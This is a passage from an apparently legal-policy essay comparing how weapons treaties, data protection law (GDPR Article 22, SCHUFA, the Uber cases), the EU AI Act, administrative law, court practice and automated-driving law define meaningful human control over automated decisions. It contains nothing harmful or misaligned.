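| 2 | The program suggests targets and the person chooses | By default |
| 3 | The program selects targets and the person must approve them | For targets planned in advance, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| 4 | The program selects and attacks, and the person can abort | For purely defensive weapons aimed at objects, such as incoming missiles |
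| 5 | The program selects and attacks alone, following the mission's goals | Only if area and time are so narrow that a person has in effect chosen the target |

Every weapon would need level 1 or 2 human control unless states had agreed on an exception. The exceptions would be if-then rules about what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in a well-structured setting, then a supervisor with the power to abort would be enough. The ability to learn, work in a swarm or wait in the air for targets would be a reason to require more human control.

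The history of the Brimstone, a British missile, supports their caution about level 5. An early version searched for targets by itself within an area that the operator had set. This did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a laser-guided version that let a person select the target.

The default is harder to defend because the CCW works by consensus. If states had to agree on exceptions there, a single state could keep a rival's missile shield unlawful by withholding its agreement. It would be safer for the treaty itself to list the exceptions that most states already accept. The levels also leave out how much time the person has.

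Crootof doubts that control can secure accountability. In *A Meaningful Floor for Meaningful Human Control*, she imagines a well-informed, well-trained operator who deploys a thoroughly tested weapon, which then behaves unexpectedly and causes a serious violation. An inquiry could identify the person in control, but she argues that nobody has committed a crime, because nobody acted wilfully. She would instead make states pay compensation for "war torts". Amoroso and Tamburrini reply to such proposals that compensation cannot replace a criminal trial, because it repairs harm but does not condemn a wrong. Both points seem right, so a control requirement should at least ensure that somebody knew enough about the weapon to be at fault for using it badly.

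### Limits that people set before launch

The strictest definitions of control would outlaw weapons that armies have used for centuries. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns on military robots, proposed requiring commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a way to suspend the attack rapidly. Crootof objects, following a paper from the Center for a New American Security, that people have fired weapons without a perfect view of the target since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a projectile.

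Crootof also compares attacking the same target with a crewed bomber and with a precision-guided munition. The crew has more control during the flight, but the munition may well be more accurate, need less explosive force and expose fewer people to danger. Crootof would therefore reject any definition that increases human control but puts soldiers and civilians at greater risk. Her "floor" protects people by limiting how much control anyone may demand. But applying it depends on evidence that the more autonomous weapon is safer, and the army that wants to use the weapon holds most of that evidence.

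Delegations made a similar case during the final week of expert talks, according to the United Nations' transcript of the *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Singapore objected to a proposal that people remain able to give effect to their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. An air defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for anyone to intervene usefully. Israel pointed out that people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon.

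The ICRC, which wants a binding treaty, accepts much of this. It told the group that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but that people must control the weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack. To do that, they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. So the serious disagreement is about when limits set before launch are enough.

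The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of control helps answer this. A commander controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she did not. An order to intercept missiles over an empty stretch of sea can meet this definition, because the situation when the weapon fires will resemble the one she had in mind. The definition is much harder to meet with the Harpy NG, an Israeli weapon that can circle for up to nine hours in search of enemy radar. During that time the enemy may move a mobile radar next to a hospital, and an order that was sound at launch would then lead to a strike beside the hospital.

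Limits set before launch are thus sufficient for as long as the facts they are based on are likely to hold. A drafter can make this a criterion by requiring the user to record how long the information about the area will stay reliable, and the weapon to stop searching when that time runs out.

### Dignity

Someone could accept all of this and still object to machines that kill soldiers. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even in war, a decision to kill must be compatible with acknowledging the enemy as persons. If a machine launches the attack, nobody has decided that this person should die, which Sparrow finds profoundly disrespectful. Susanne Burri replies that a robot following its program shows no more disrespect than a lion does to its prey. Her reply doesn't fully answer the objection, which is less about the robot's attitude than about the people who left the decision to it.

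A better objection to the dignity argument is that the law already permits a good deal of killing in which nobody considers the victims individually. Gunners may shell an enemy trench without considering any of the soldiers in it. If dignity requires somebody to decide about each death, ordinary artillery violates it too. A more modest version of the argument would require somebody to decide to use lethal force against a particular group at a particular time and place. That is close to what Article 36 asks for with individual attacks, and it counts most strongly against a weapon that roams an area searching for people.

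The ICRC wants to prohibit such weapons, meaning those triggered by a person's presence or proximity, or whose target profile represents people. The main reason in its working paper is the danger of unlawful killing. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which these weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces would acquire them, although human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary. One can therefore support the ban without accepting Sparrow's argument. The July 2026 draft that the ICRC was commenting on did not contain the ban.

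### Whether existing law is enough

Russia maintains that no new restrictions are needed. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that human control is an important element in complying with the law, but that states should decide its forms and methods, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States also opposes new binding rules because it considers existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

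This view has some merit, because the three principles already yield most of the criteria above and apply to weapons not yet invented. A separate control standard could also conflict with them, as Crootof fears. But if each state decides what control means, the state that wants to use a weapon also decides whether its own control was adequate. Austria warned at the same meeting that a myriad of national interpretations could undermine the law.

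Existing law has a further gap because the duty to take precautions covers only what is *feasible*, which depends on the equipment. If an army buys a weapon with no radio link, its commanders cannot cancel an attack and can truthfully say that cancelling was not feasible. They must choose among the available weapons with care for civilians, but that does not help if every available weapon has the same defect. A requirement of control can close this gap because it applies earlier, when the weapon is designed and bought.

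### What the qualifiers did

The US Department of Defense kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it revised its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023. US officials have explained that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and functions of the same weapon. The detailed rules in the 2012 directive were stricter than this phrase. They allowed supervised weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden attacks, as long as the weapons did not select people as targets, and required senior officials to approve most other autonomous weapons.

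The Geneva draft of December 2025, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, contained the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which, unlike the American phrase, mentioned control as well as judgment. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair had asked states in 2025 whether the expression allowed people to act more indirectly, for instance before a weapon selects its target. "Meaningful" was no longer in the central phrase. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the last session whose title ends in "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

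During that session, the chair proposed the words "control and human judgment" instead. Delegations in the United Nations transcript treated the change in word order as important. Israel welcomed it because the old order made it easy to read the phrase as requiring ongoing human control over the weapon. Britain supported it because it sees human mechanisms as only one part of the controls that compliance may require. Portugal had insisted that control must be human. Greece preferred the old order but could accept the new one because other words in the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

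The phrase "human judgment and control" naturally means that both the judgment and the control are human. If the order changes to "control and human judgment", a reader can take "human" to describe only the judgment, and software that keeps a drone inside a boundary might then count as the control. A drafter who wants a person to have control should write "human control" or name the person in a separate sentence.

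Delegations also disagreed over the wording of the draft's list of measures. Bangladesh worried that expressions such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional. The ICRC read "can" to mean that the user must be able to impose the limit, whether or not they use it in a given case. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations. Several states asked to restore a reference to the number of engagements, which had been dropped from the draft. A limit on that number would have been the easiest for an inspector to check, and the closest to Article 36's concern about the size of an attack.

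To Austria's regret, the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters because he could not find an acceptable verb. He explained in another United Nations transcript that some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing obligations.

A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye declared that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL", and that nobody should read them as requiring constant direct control over a weapon. It added that "must" in the text only reflects duties that each state already has. The statement does not bind other states, but it will make it harder to argue later that all states had agreed on a new standard.

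### Two more years

Supporters of a treaty had mixed feelings about the report. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not fully reflect the progress of the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. In October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee of the CCW's Review Conference, proposed that states negotiate a treaty and complete a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). Seven countries had called for a draft by 2027.

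The conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked the mandate under the consensus rule, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The states gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

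The group will draft the provisions in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what form they should take. Until states agree on something more specific, each army's own rules will determine how long a weapon may search for targets and how many strikes one human judgment may cover.

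## Decisions about individuals: control that protects the person affected

The question of how many strikes one human judgment may cover has a counterpart in office work. A recruiter can reject 180 job applicants with one click without considering any of them individually.

Two legal principles apply to decisions about individuals. The first is that a person should consider any consequential decision before someone is subjected to it. The second, which applies to public power, is that the official to whom the law gives a power must use it personally, for reasons that the person affected can contest. Any competent reviewer who can change the result may satisfy the first principle, but the second requires that particular official.

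The first principle dates back to a French law of 1978 that barred courts from judging human behaviour solely by automated processing, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*. A 1995 European directive generalised the rule, which is now in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

### Article 22 and the token gesture

Article 22 protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. Automatically refusing an online credit application is one of the regulation's examples of a similarly significant effect. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception,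 it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

European regulators read Article 22 as a prohibition, although it is worded as a right. This reading protects people who do not know that a machine decided their case and so would not invoke a right.

The regulators' guidelines of 2017 and 2018 require human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", so that organisations cannot escape Article 22 by having someone click "accept". The reviewer needs "authority and competence to change the decision" and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the person affected adds, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*.

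The threshold for meaningful involvement matters because meeting it takes a decision outside Article 22. The person then loses the specific rights to obtain human intervention and contest the result, although other laws may still provide a way to complain. If the threshold were low, a careless reviewer could therefore leave people worse off than having no reviewer. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review in the British public sector, distinguishes two roles of a reviewer's work. It helps to determine whether a decision was solely automated, and data protection law may also require it.

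The Dutch data protection regulator turned the guidelines into practical questions in a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The draft starts with what a person can notice and a program may miss. A program might treat an unusually large amount as a sign of fraud when somebody has misplaced a comma. It might flag a warehouse worker for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment. It might also miss that an empty address field may belong to someone whose address is protected.

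To catch such errors, the reviewer needs information that the program did not have, or at least permission to look for it. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warns that if reviewers cannot decide which factors are relevant, the decision may still count as solely automated. It also accepts that more information is not always better, because reviewers have biases and contacting someone for more details can burden that person.

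In another of its examples, about authority, an intermediary that assesses insurance claims tells both its software designers and its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Each reviewer can still approve a claim, but the instruction makes that power much less useful to the policyholder. An investigator who checks only the options on the reviewer's screen would miss the instruction. The regulator published its final guidance in July 2025, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

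### When a score is already the decision

The guidelines focus on the person at the end of the process. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered an earlier step, the credit score, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the details secret, arguing that it only supplied information and the lender made the decisions.

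The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. Article 22 can therefore apply even if a person at the lender makes the final decision, according to a document from the Dutch parliament.

The Court again relied on the purpose of the law when it treated the agency as a decision-maker. If the lender had been the only decision-maker, the applicant could have demanded an explanation only from a company that did not know how the score worked. The agency knew, but would have owed her no explanation under the rules on automated decisions.

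A later ruling made the explanation more useful. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of a credit agency's automated assessment. In February 2025, the EU court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied. If the agency claimed trade secrets, it had to put that claim before the competent authority or court rather than simply refuse. Rijo reports that an Austrian court then ordered a credit agency to supply the information within four weeks.

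The SCHUFA ruling worried public bodies that use software to choose which files to examine. The Dutch tax ministry asked whether it could keep selecting tax returns and benefit applications automatically. In its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the Dutch regulator accepted automated selection if meaningful human intervention follows. This seems right where selection only leads an official to open a file. But the regulator also found that the tax authority did not always have such intervention, or could not yet prove it did.

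"Draws strongly" is a standard, and measuring how strongly a reviewer relies on a score is partly a matter of statistics. If a bank rejects 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, that suggests strong reliance, but the rate could also be that high because reviewers examined every file carefully and the score was very accurate. An investigator would also have to check what reviewers decided when the score conflicted with the rest of the file.

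### The Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola tested the guidelines in the Amsterdam courts, because the companies had their European bases in the city. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said staff in Kraków had investigated the cases, and in 2021 a lower court accepted this as human involvement.

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that Uber had not shown that its staff's role was much more than symbolic. Uber had not adequately explained what qualifications or knowledge the staff had, and the drivers had no real chance to discuss the accusations before losing their accounts. In the Ola case, the court also treated automated fraud scores and earnings profiles as decisions under Article 22, because of how they could affect drivers' work.

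The two courts judged the same arrangement, but the court of appeal reached a different result, largely because it expected Uber to produce evidence of meaningful review. A driver could hardly have proved what someone in Kraków had read. Placing the burden of proof on the company also gives it a reason to keep records of its reviews.

In a later and much larger case, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 after complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers flagged for suspected fraud and drivers with low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The fine also covered Uber's failure to inform drivers properly.

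The French regulator CNIL, which cooperated in the investigation, refers in *Automated decisions* (2026) to a "complete absence of human intervention". Given that finding, there was no need to decide how much human involvement is meaningful. Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and opportunities to dispute a decision, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company has appealed.

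### "Meaningful" in a British statute

Since 5 February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The more a profile determined the result, the harder it should be to argue that the human involvement was meaningful.

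The Act also changes the legal consequences of the test. Under the GDPR, a solely automated decision with significant effects is unlawful unless an exception applies. In Britain such a decision is now generally lawful, but the organisation must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

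This could reduce token human involvement, because a company that wants to automate no longer needs somebody to click "accept" just to claim that a human decided. It can admit that the decision was automated and provide the safeguards. But people lose the assurance that somebody considered their case before the decision took effect.

Ministers can make regulations, subject to approval by both Houses of Parliament, stating that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. This power could make the law clearer, for example by excluding any review in which the official sees only a score. However, a minister could also use it to declare that a ten-second check is meaningful. Parliament would have little to judge such a regulation against, because the Act does not state the purpose of human involvement. A drafter who gives ministers this kind of power should state that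 purpose and allow them only to add requirements.

The Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being "an opportunity" to "accept, reject or influence the decision". An official with a working "reject" button would meet that test even if they never pressed it, but might fail the ordinary test, which requires meaningful human involvement.

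When the police make automated decisions, the Act sometimes substitutes human review for the person's own challenge. If telling a suspect about a decision would damage an investigation, the police may withhold the information. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The reviewer has to check the decision more carefully because the suspect cannot point out errors.

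The ICO, the British regulator, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the draft calls for reviewers who have real authority, understand the output and can override it. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* explains that the draft does not cover systems that only apply rules a human has already set, such as accepting payment cards by type. In *AdTech 3.0*, published on 13 November 2026, the ICO still described its guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming".

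The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* notes that involvement can vary within a single recruitment process. A hiring manager may weigh the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but reject another candidate with a click because of a low score. A person has then considered everyone the employer hired, but the rejected candidates are the ones who most need protection. Involvement therefore has to be judged case by case rather than on average. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also notes evidence that organisations apply the concept of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

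### California lists what the reviewer must do

California's privacy regulator avoided the adjective. Its rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which happens when a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer to do three things:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
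- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

The duties for businesses that use such technology apply from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo.

This list is easier to apply than the word "meaningful". An inspector can ask a reviewer what a score of 62 means, look up which documents they opened and find out whether anyone else had to approve an override. The list also covers most of what the European guidelines require. The main difference is that the Californian rule states its conditions, so a business doesn't have to infer them from the word "meaningful".

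Applying the list still requires judgment, since people can disagree about how much reading counts as analysis. The list also omits time and independence. A reviewer may understand the score, have formal authority and open every file, yet have only 20 seconds for each one and a manager who complains about overrides. The requirement to analyse the information would probably exclude the worst cases, but a drafter who borrows the list should add requirements for sufficient time and independence.

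### "Effective" oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, including many used for recruitment, credit scoring, and decisions about public benefits or asylum. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It also lists what the overseer must be able to do, as appropriate and proportionate.

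| Ability | What an inspector could look for |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | Training on known failures, and alerts when the pattern of outputs changes |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output | Instructions to examine the file before looking at the score |
| Interpret the output correctly | Whether the overseer can explain what a given score means |
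| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all | A working override that needs nobody else's permission |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | A stop procedure that someone has tested |

The second ability concerns what psychologists call automation bias. Designers can address this bias by choosing when to show the recommendation. However, an inspector will find it harder to establish what an overseer was aware of than to check whether a stop button works.

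Article 14 does not generally require anyone to use these five abilities in each case. An overseer could monitor thousands of automated decisions and intervene when something looks wrong. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

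The organisation that uses the system has duties too. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Otherwise, a supplier could deliver a well-designed override and an employer could assign oversight to a trainee who is afraid to use it.

"Effective" in Article 14 refers to the aim of reducing risk. A reviewer who reads every file but never notices that the system marks down women would not reduce that risk, while a statistician who never decides a case might spot the bias within a week. Article 14 therefore protects people as a group better than it protects a person whose unusual circumstances nobody considered, which is the problem Article 22 addresses.

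Software that acts in several steps makes oversight harder. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes recruitment agents that screen CVs, rank candidates and draft rejection emails. If such an agent also sends the emails, the overseer needs to intervene between the ranking and the sending. A European technical standard on human oversight should give designers more detail, but it was still a working draft in early 2026.

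Article 14 was due to apply to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these duties until December 2027 at the latest. The European Parliament has since approved an amending law that delays some of the Act's provisions, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. Employers and banks should therefore use the date in the amended Act.

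Article 22 of the GDPR has not changed so far. The Commission has proposed rewording it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still had to negotiate with the Parliament, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

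### Public power and the right official

Public bodies must also comply with administrative law, which limits who may use a power and how. The English case *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953) illustrates the first limit. A local board had the legal power to suspend dock workers, but it left the suspensions to the port manager. The Court of Appeal held that the suspensions had no legal effect because the board could not delegate this disciplinary power, however well the manager knew the docks.

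The rule cannot apply strictly, because a minister cannot personally decide every case that the law assigns to ministers. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English courts accepted that civil servants may act in a minister's name, since the minister answers to Parliament for what they do. This reasoning is hard to apply to software that nobody in the department understands or supervises. Legislators can solve the problem by explicitly authorising automation. Under Britain's Social Security Act 1998, a computer may make certain benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation.

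An official can formally hold a power but let someone else make the decision. In *H Lavender & Son v Minister of Housing* (1970), a company wanted to extract gravel from farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was not to allow such work if the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let his colleague decide. Lawyers call this fettering a discretion, since the official restricts their own choice in advance.

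An official who accepts every recommendation from a program is in much the same position as the housing minister. But public bodies may have policies, and one such policy could be to follow a reliable tool in most cases. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1971), officials had refused grants for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because officials may follow a general policy as long as they are willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

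A drafter can therefore ask whether the official would listen to a good argument against the recommendation and could act on it. The British immigration tool IPIC makes acting on it harder, because officials have to give reasons only when they reject a recommendation. That does not prove that they fetter their discretion, but requiring a short reason for accepting a recommendation as well would remove the difference.

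*Pintarich*, the Australian tax case, raises the prior question of whether anyone has made a decision at all. The majority held that a decision requires a mental process. On that view, a benefits office that sends automatic refusals without legal authority to automate them may not have decided the applications, and an applicant could ask a court to order it to decide. But an automatic approval might not bind the office either, just as Pintarich could not rely on the letter he received.

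The EU court took nearly the opposite view in SCHUFA, where a score counted as a decision even though no person had reached a conclusion. The two courts were guarding against different problems. In data protection law, if a "decision" required a human mind, a fully automated process would escape the rules meant for it. In administrative law, the requirement ensures that the official who holds a power actually uses it. Legislators who automate public decisions should therefore state that the output counts as the authority's decision, so that the person affected can rely on it and challenge it.

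To challenge a decision, the person affected also needs to know the reasons for it. In 2019 the Italian Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled on an algorithm in a case teachers brought against the education ministry. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, report that the court accepted that automation could be efficient, but required the authority to translate the technical formula into a legal rule that citizens and judges can understand. A teacher can dispute a rule that puts seniority before family ties much more easily than an unexplained numerical score.

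### Judges

Judges exercise public power too, but they must also be independent and give reasons for their judgments. Amoroso and Tamburrini, whose three roles for people in control of weapons also apply here, want a judge to catch the software's errors, be accountable for the outcome and be the moral agent who decides about another person's freedom or welfare. They distinguish four levels of control:

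| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| L0 | The judge decides with a program's support |
| L1 | The program suggests a result and the judge approves it or justifies a different one |
| L2 | The program issues a binding decision, which a judge checks if a party asks |
| L3 | The program's decision is binding and final |

For decisions about personal freedom or family relationships, they accept L0 or, at most, L1. Routine matters could be left to L1 or L2. L3 would be acceptable only for rights that people are free to give up, and only if everyone concerned gives informed consent.

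L1 has the same weakness as IPIC, because the judge has to give reasons only when departing from the program. A busy judge may follow the program to save time, and one who often departs from it may stand out in the court's statistics. If those statistics affected promotions, the software's supplier would gain influence over judges that the law denies even to ministers. Judges should therefore give reasons for every decision, and nobody should assess them by how often they follow the program.

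In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis objected that the judge who sentenced him had considered a risk score from a program whose method its owner kept secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores but not to let them determine the sentence, and it required judges to explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. The defendant can challenge that explanation on appeal, although a judge who was swayed by the score could still write down other reasons afterwards.

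Amoroso and Tamburrini add that a program that learns from past judgments and applies them uniformly makes the law more predictable but may, in the long term, stop it from responding to changes in society. Checking whether individual judgments are correct would not reveal this problem. The risk is a reason to have judges decide some cases afresh, even if the program is very accurate.

### The same reviewer under each regime

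The recruiter from the beginning of this section had 200 applications that a program had ranked. She spent two minutes on each of the top 20 and rejected the other 180 with one click. She was well trained, knew the program's weaknesses and was allowed to override any ranking.

| Regime | Did she do enough for the 180? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not, because she did not assess their data | The rejections are unlawful unless an exception applies |
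| British Act | Probably not, because the profile determined the result | The rejections are generally lawful, but the employer owes safeguards |
| California's rules | No, because she did not analyse the output together with other information | The employer has duties such as giving notice and, with exceptions, an opt-out |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Possibly, because she was able to oversee the system | The employer may have complied with this duty |

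Her powers and her use of them are the same under every regime. The result differs under the AI Act because it concerns her ability to oversee the system, whereas the other regimes concern what she did in each case. An employer who complies with Article 14 could still violate Article 22.

If she rejected 180 housing applications this way as a council housing officer, she would also need legal authority to decide them, and a court could quash the rejections if she treated the ranking as binding. A judge who decided 180 bail applications this way would fail on almost every ground, since each applicant is entitled to a judge's own reasoned decision.

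### Would a right to appeal protect people better?

When a human must review every case, each case gets little attention. Most decisions may be correct or uncontroversial, and reviewers who see the same kind of recommendation all day can stop looking for errors. With appeals, reviewers can concentrate on people who believe something went wrong. These people can also supply facts that were never in the file, like the warehouse worker's dental appointment.

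An invented example shows when this argument succeeds. An authority makes 10,000 decisions a year, of which 500 are wrongful refusals, and its staff have 1,000 hours for review. If they check every case, they have six minutes for each. Suppose they catch 30% of the wrongful refusals, or 150. If they hear only appeals, they can spend an hour on each of up to 1,000 cases. Suppose they then correct 80% of the wrongful refusals that people appeal against.

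Appeals do better only if more than 37.5% of the people the authority wrongly refused use them (500 × 0.375 × 0.8 = 150). If half of them appeal, staff correct 200 errors. If only a fifth do, staff correct 80. The best arrangement therefore depends heavily on whether people know about the decision, understand it and have the time and confidence to object. Rijo notes that most people learn about an automated decision only by asking an organisation for their data.

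The timing of the loss also matters. An Uber driver whose account is blocked cannot earn money on the platform while waiting for an appeal. The Dutch regulator's deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed such decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Amoroso and Tamburrini likewise reject L2 for fundamental rights because the machine's decision would apply until somebody challenged it.

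Appeals are a reasonable substitute for earlier review if the loss is small, the person will certainly hear about it and the authority can fully reverse it. California already allows something similar, in that a business can often avoid offering an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. That reviewer must not simply run the program again, and the appellant should not have to disprove an unexplained score.

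The law can also treat favourable and unfavourable decisions differently. The British rules for the police cover only automated decisions with adverse effects. A benefits office could likewise approve clear applications automatically and send every proposed refusal to an official. Nobody would then lose a benefit before a person had considered the case. In the invented example, if 2,000 of the 10,000 decisions were refusals, the official would have 30 minutes for each instead of six.

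## Driving and medical care: control that answers to a duty of care

An official with 30 minutes for each refusal can read the file, but a driver whose car hands back control on a motorway may have only a few seconds to respond. Driving law and medical law both protect people from physical harm, largely through a duty of care, the duty to take reasonable steps to avoid injuring others. Human control is good enough in these domains if it lets somebody meet that duty. But road law has begun to let a machine take over the driver's role entirely, while medical law still relies on a qualified professional and also gives the patient a say.

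### The driver in the Vienna Convention

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic is a 1968 treaty that harmonises traffic rules. Its preamble gives road safety as one of its aims (Qanoon, *Convention on Road Traffic*, 2020). The Convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and "every driver shall at all times be able to control his vehicle" (GlobalAutoRegs, *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic*). Under Article 13, drivers must have the vehicle under control so that they can exercise due and proper care and carry out any manoeuvre the situation requires.

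By 2013, governments and carmakers were discussing whether driver assistance systems were compatible with this duty. A 2016 amendment accepted such systems if they met one of several conditions, one of which was that the driver could override them or switch them off. A second amendment, in force since 2022, added Article 34 bis. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021) contains the text. Under this article, a vehicle satisfies the requirement to have a driver while it uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules and national law on its operation.

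Such a system must exercise "dynamic control", which means performing all the real-time functions needed to move the vehicle. These include steering, watching the road, responding to events and signalling. A passenger who only enters a destination does not exercise dynamic control. The article applies only in the country whose rules the system meets, so a car might need a driver again when it crosses a border. Who is legally responsible for a crash is also left to national law.

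### Asleep with the keys

Under American drink-driving law, a person can be in control of a vehicle without moving it. Many states punish anyone who is drunk and in "actual physical control" of a vehicle. In *State v. Fleck* (2010), Minnesota's supreme court upheld the conviction of a man whom police had found drunk and asleep in the driver's seat of his parked car, with the keys in the console beside him. Nothing suggested that he had driven it that night, and the car would not start when an officer tried it weeks later.

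A sleeping man cannot put a car into whatever state he wants, so by Dennett's definition he does not control it. But the court was applying a law meant to prevent drunk driving, and prevention works best if the police can act before the person wakes up and starts the car. The court therefore asked how easily he could have become a danger.

The same aim can also narrow the test. In *Atkinson v. State* (1993), Maryland's highest court overturned the conviction of a man found asleep in a parked truck with the key in the ignition and the engine off. It held that the law did not cover people who use a vehicle only as shelter. If sleeping in the car is as criminal as driving it, a drunk person has less reason not to drive. The courts agreed on the purpose, and their main difficulty was predicting which reading would keep more drunk people off the road.

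### When a car drives "autonomously" in Britain

The British *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines control as control of the vehicle's motion. A vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". To pass the self-driving test, it must be able to travel autonomously both safely and legally. A car therefore fails if its maker relies on a human supervisor to keep it safe.

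Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", probably a company, with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the test. The entity must be of good repute and good financial standing. The "user-in-charge" is the person who sits in a position to take over while the car drives itself. This person generally commits no offence through the way the car drives, and the exceptions follow fairly closely from what the user can control.

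| Situation | Is the user-in-charge immune? |
|---|---|
| The car runs a red light while driving itself | Yes |
| The user is drunk | Not from drink-driving offences, since the immunity does not cover the driver's condition |
| The user ignores a demand to take over, and the car commits an offence after the time has run out | No, unless the car failed to deal safely with the lack of response, as its authorisation required |
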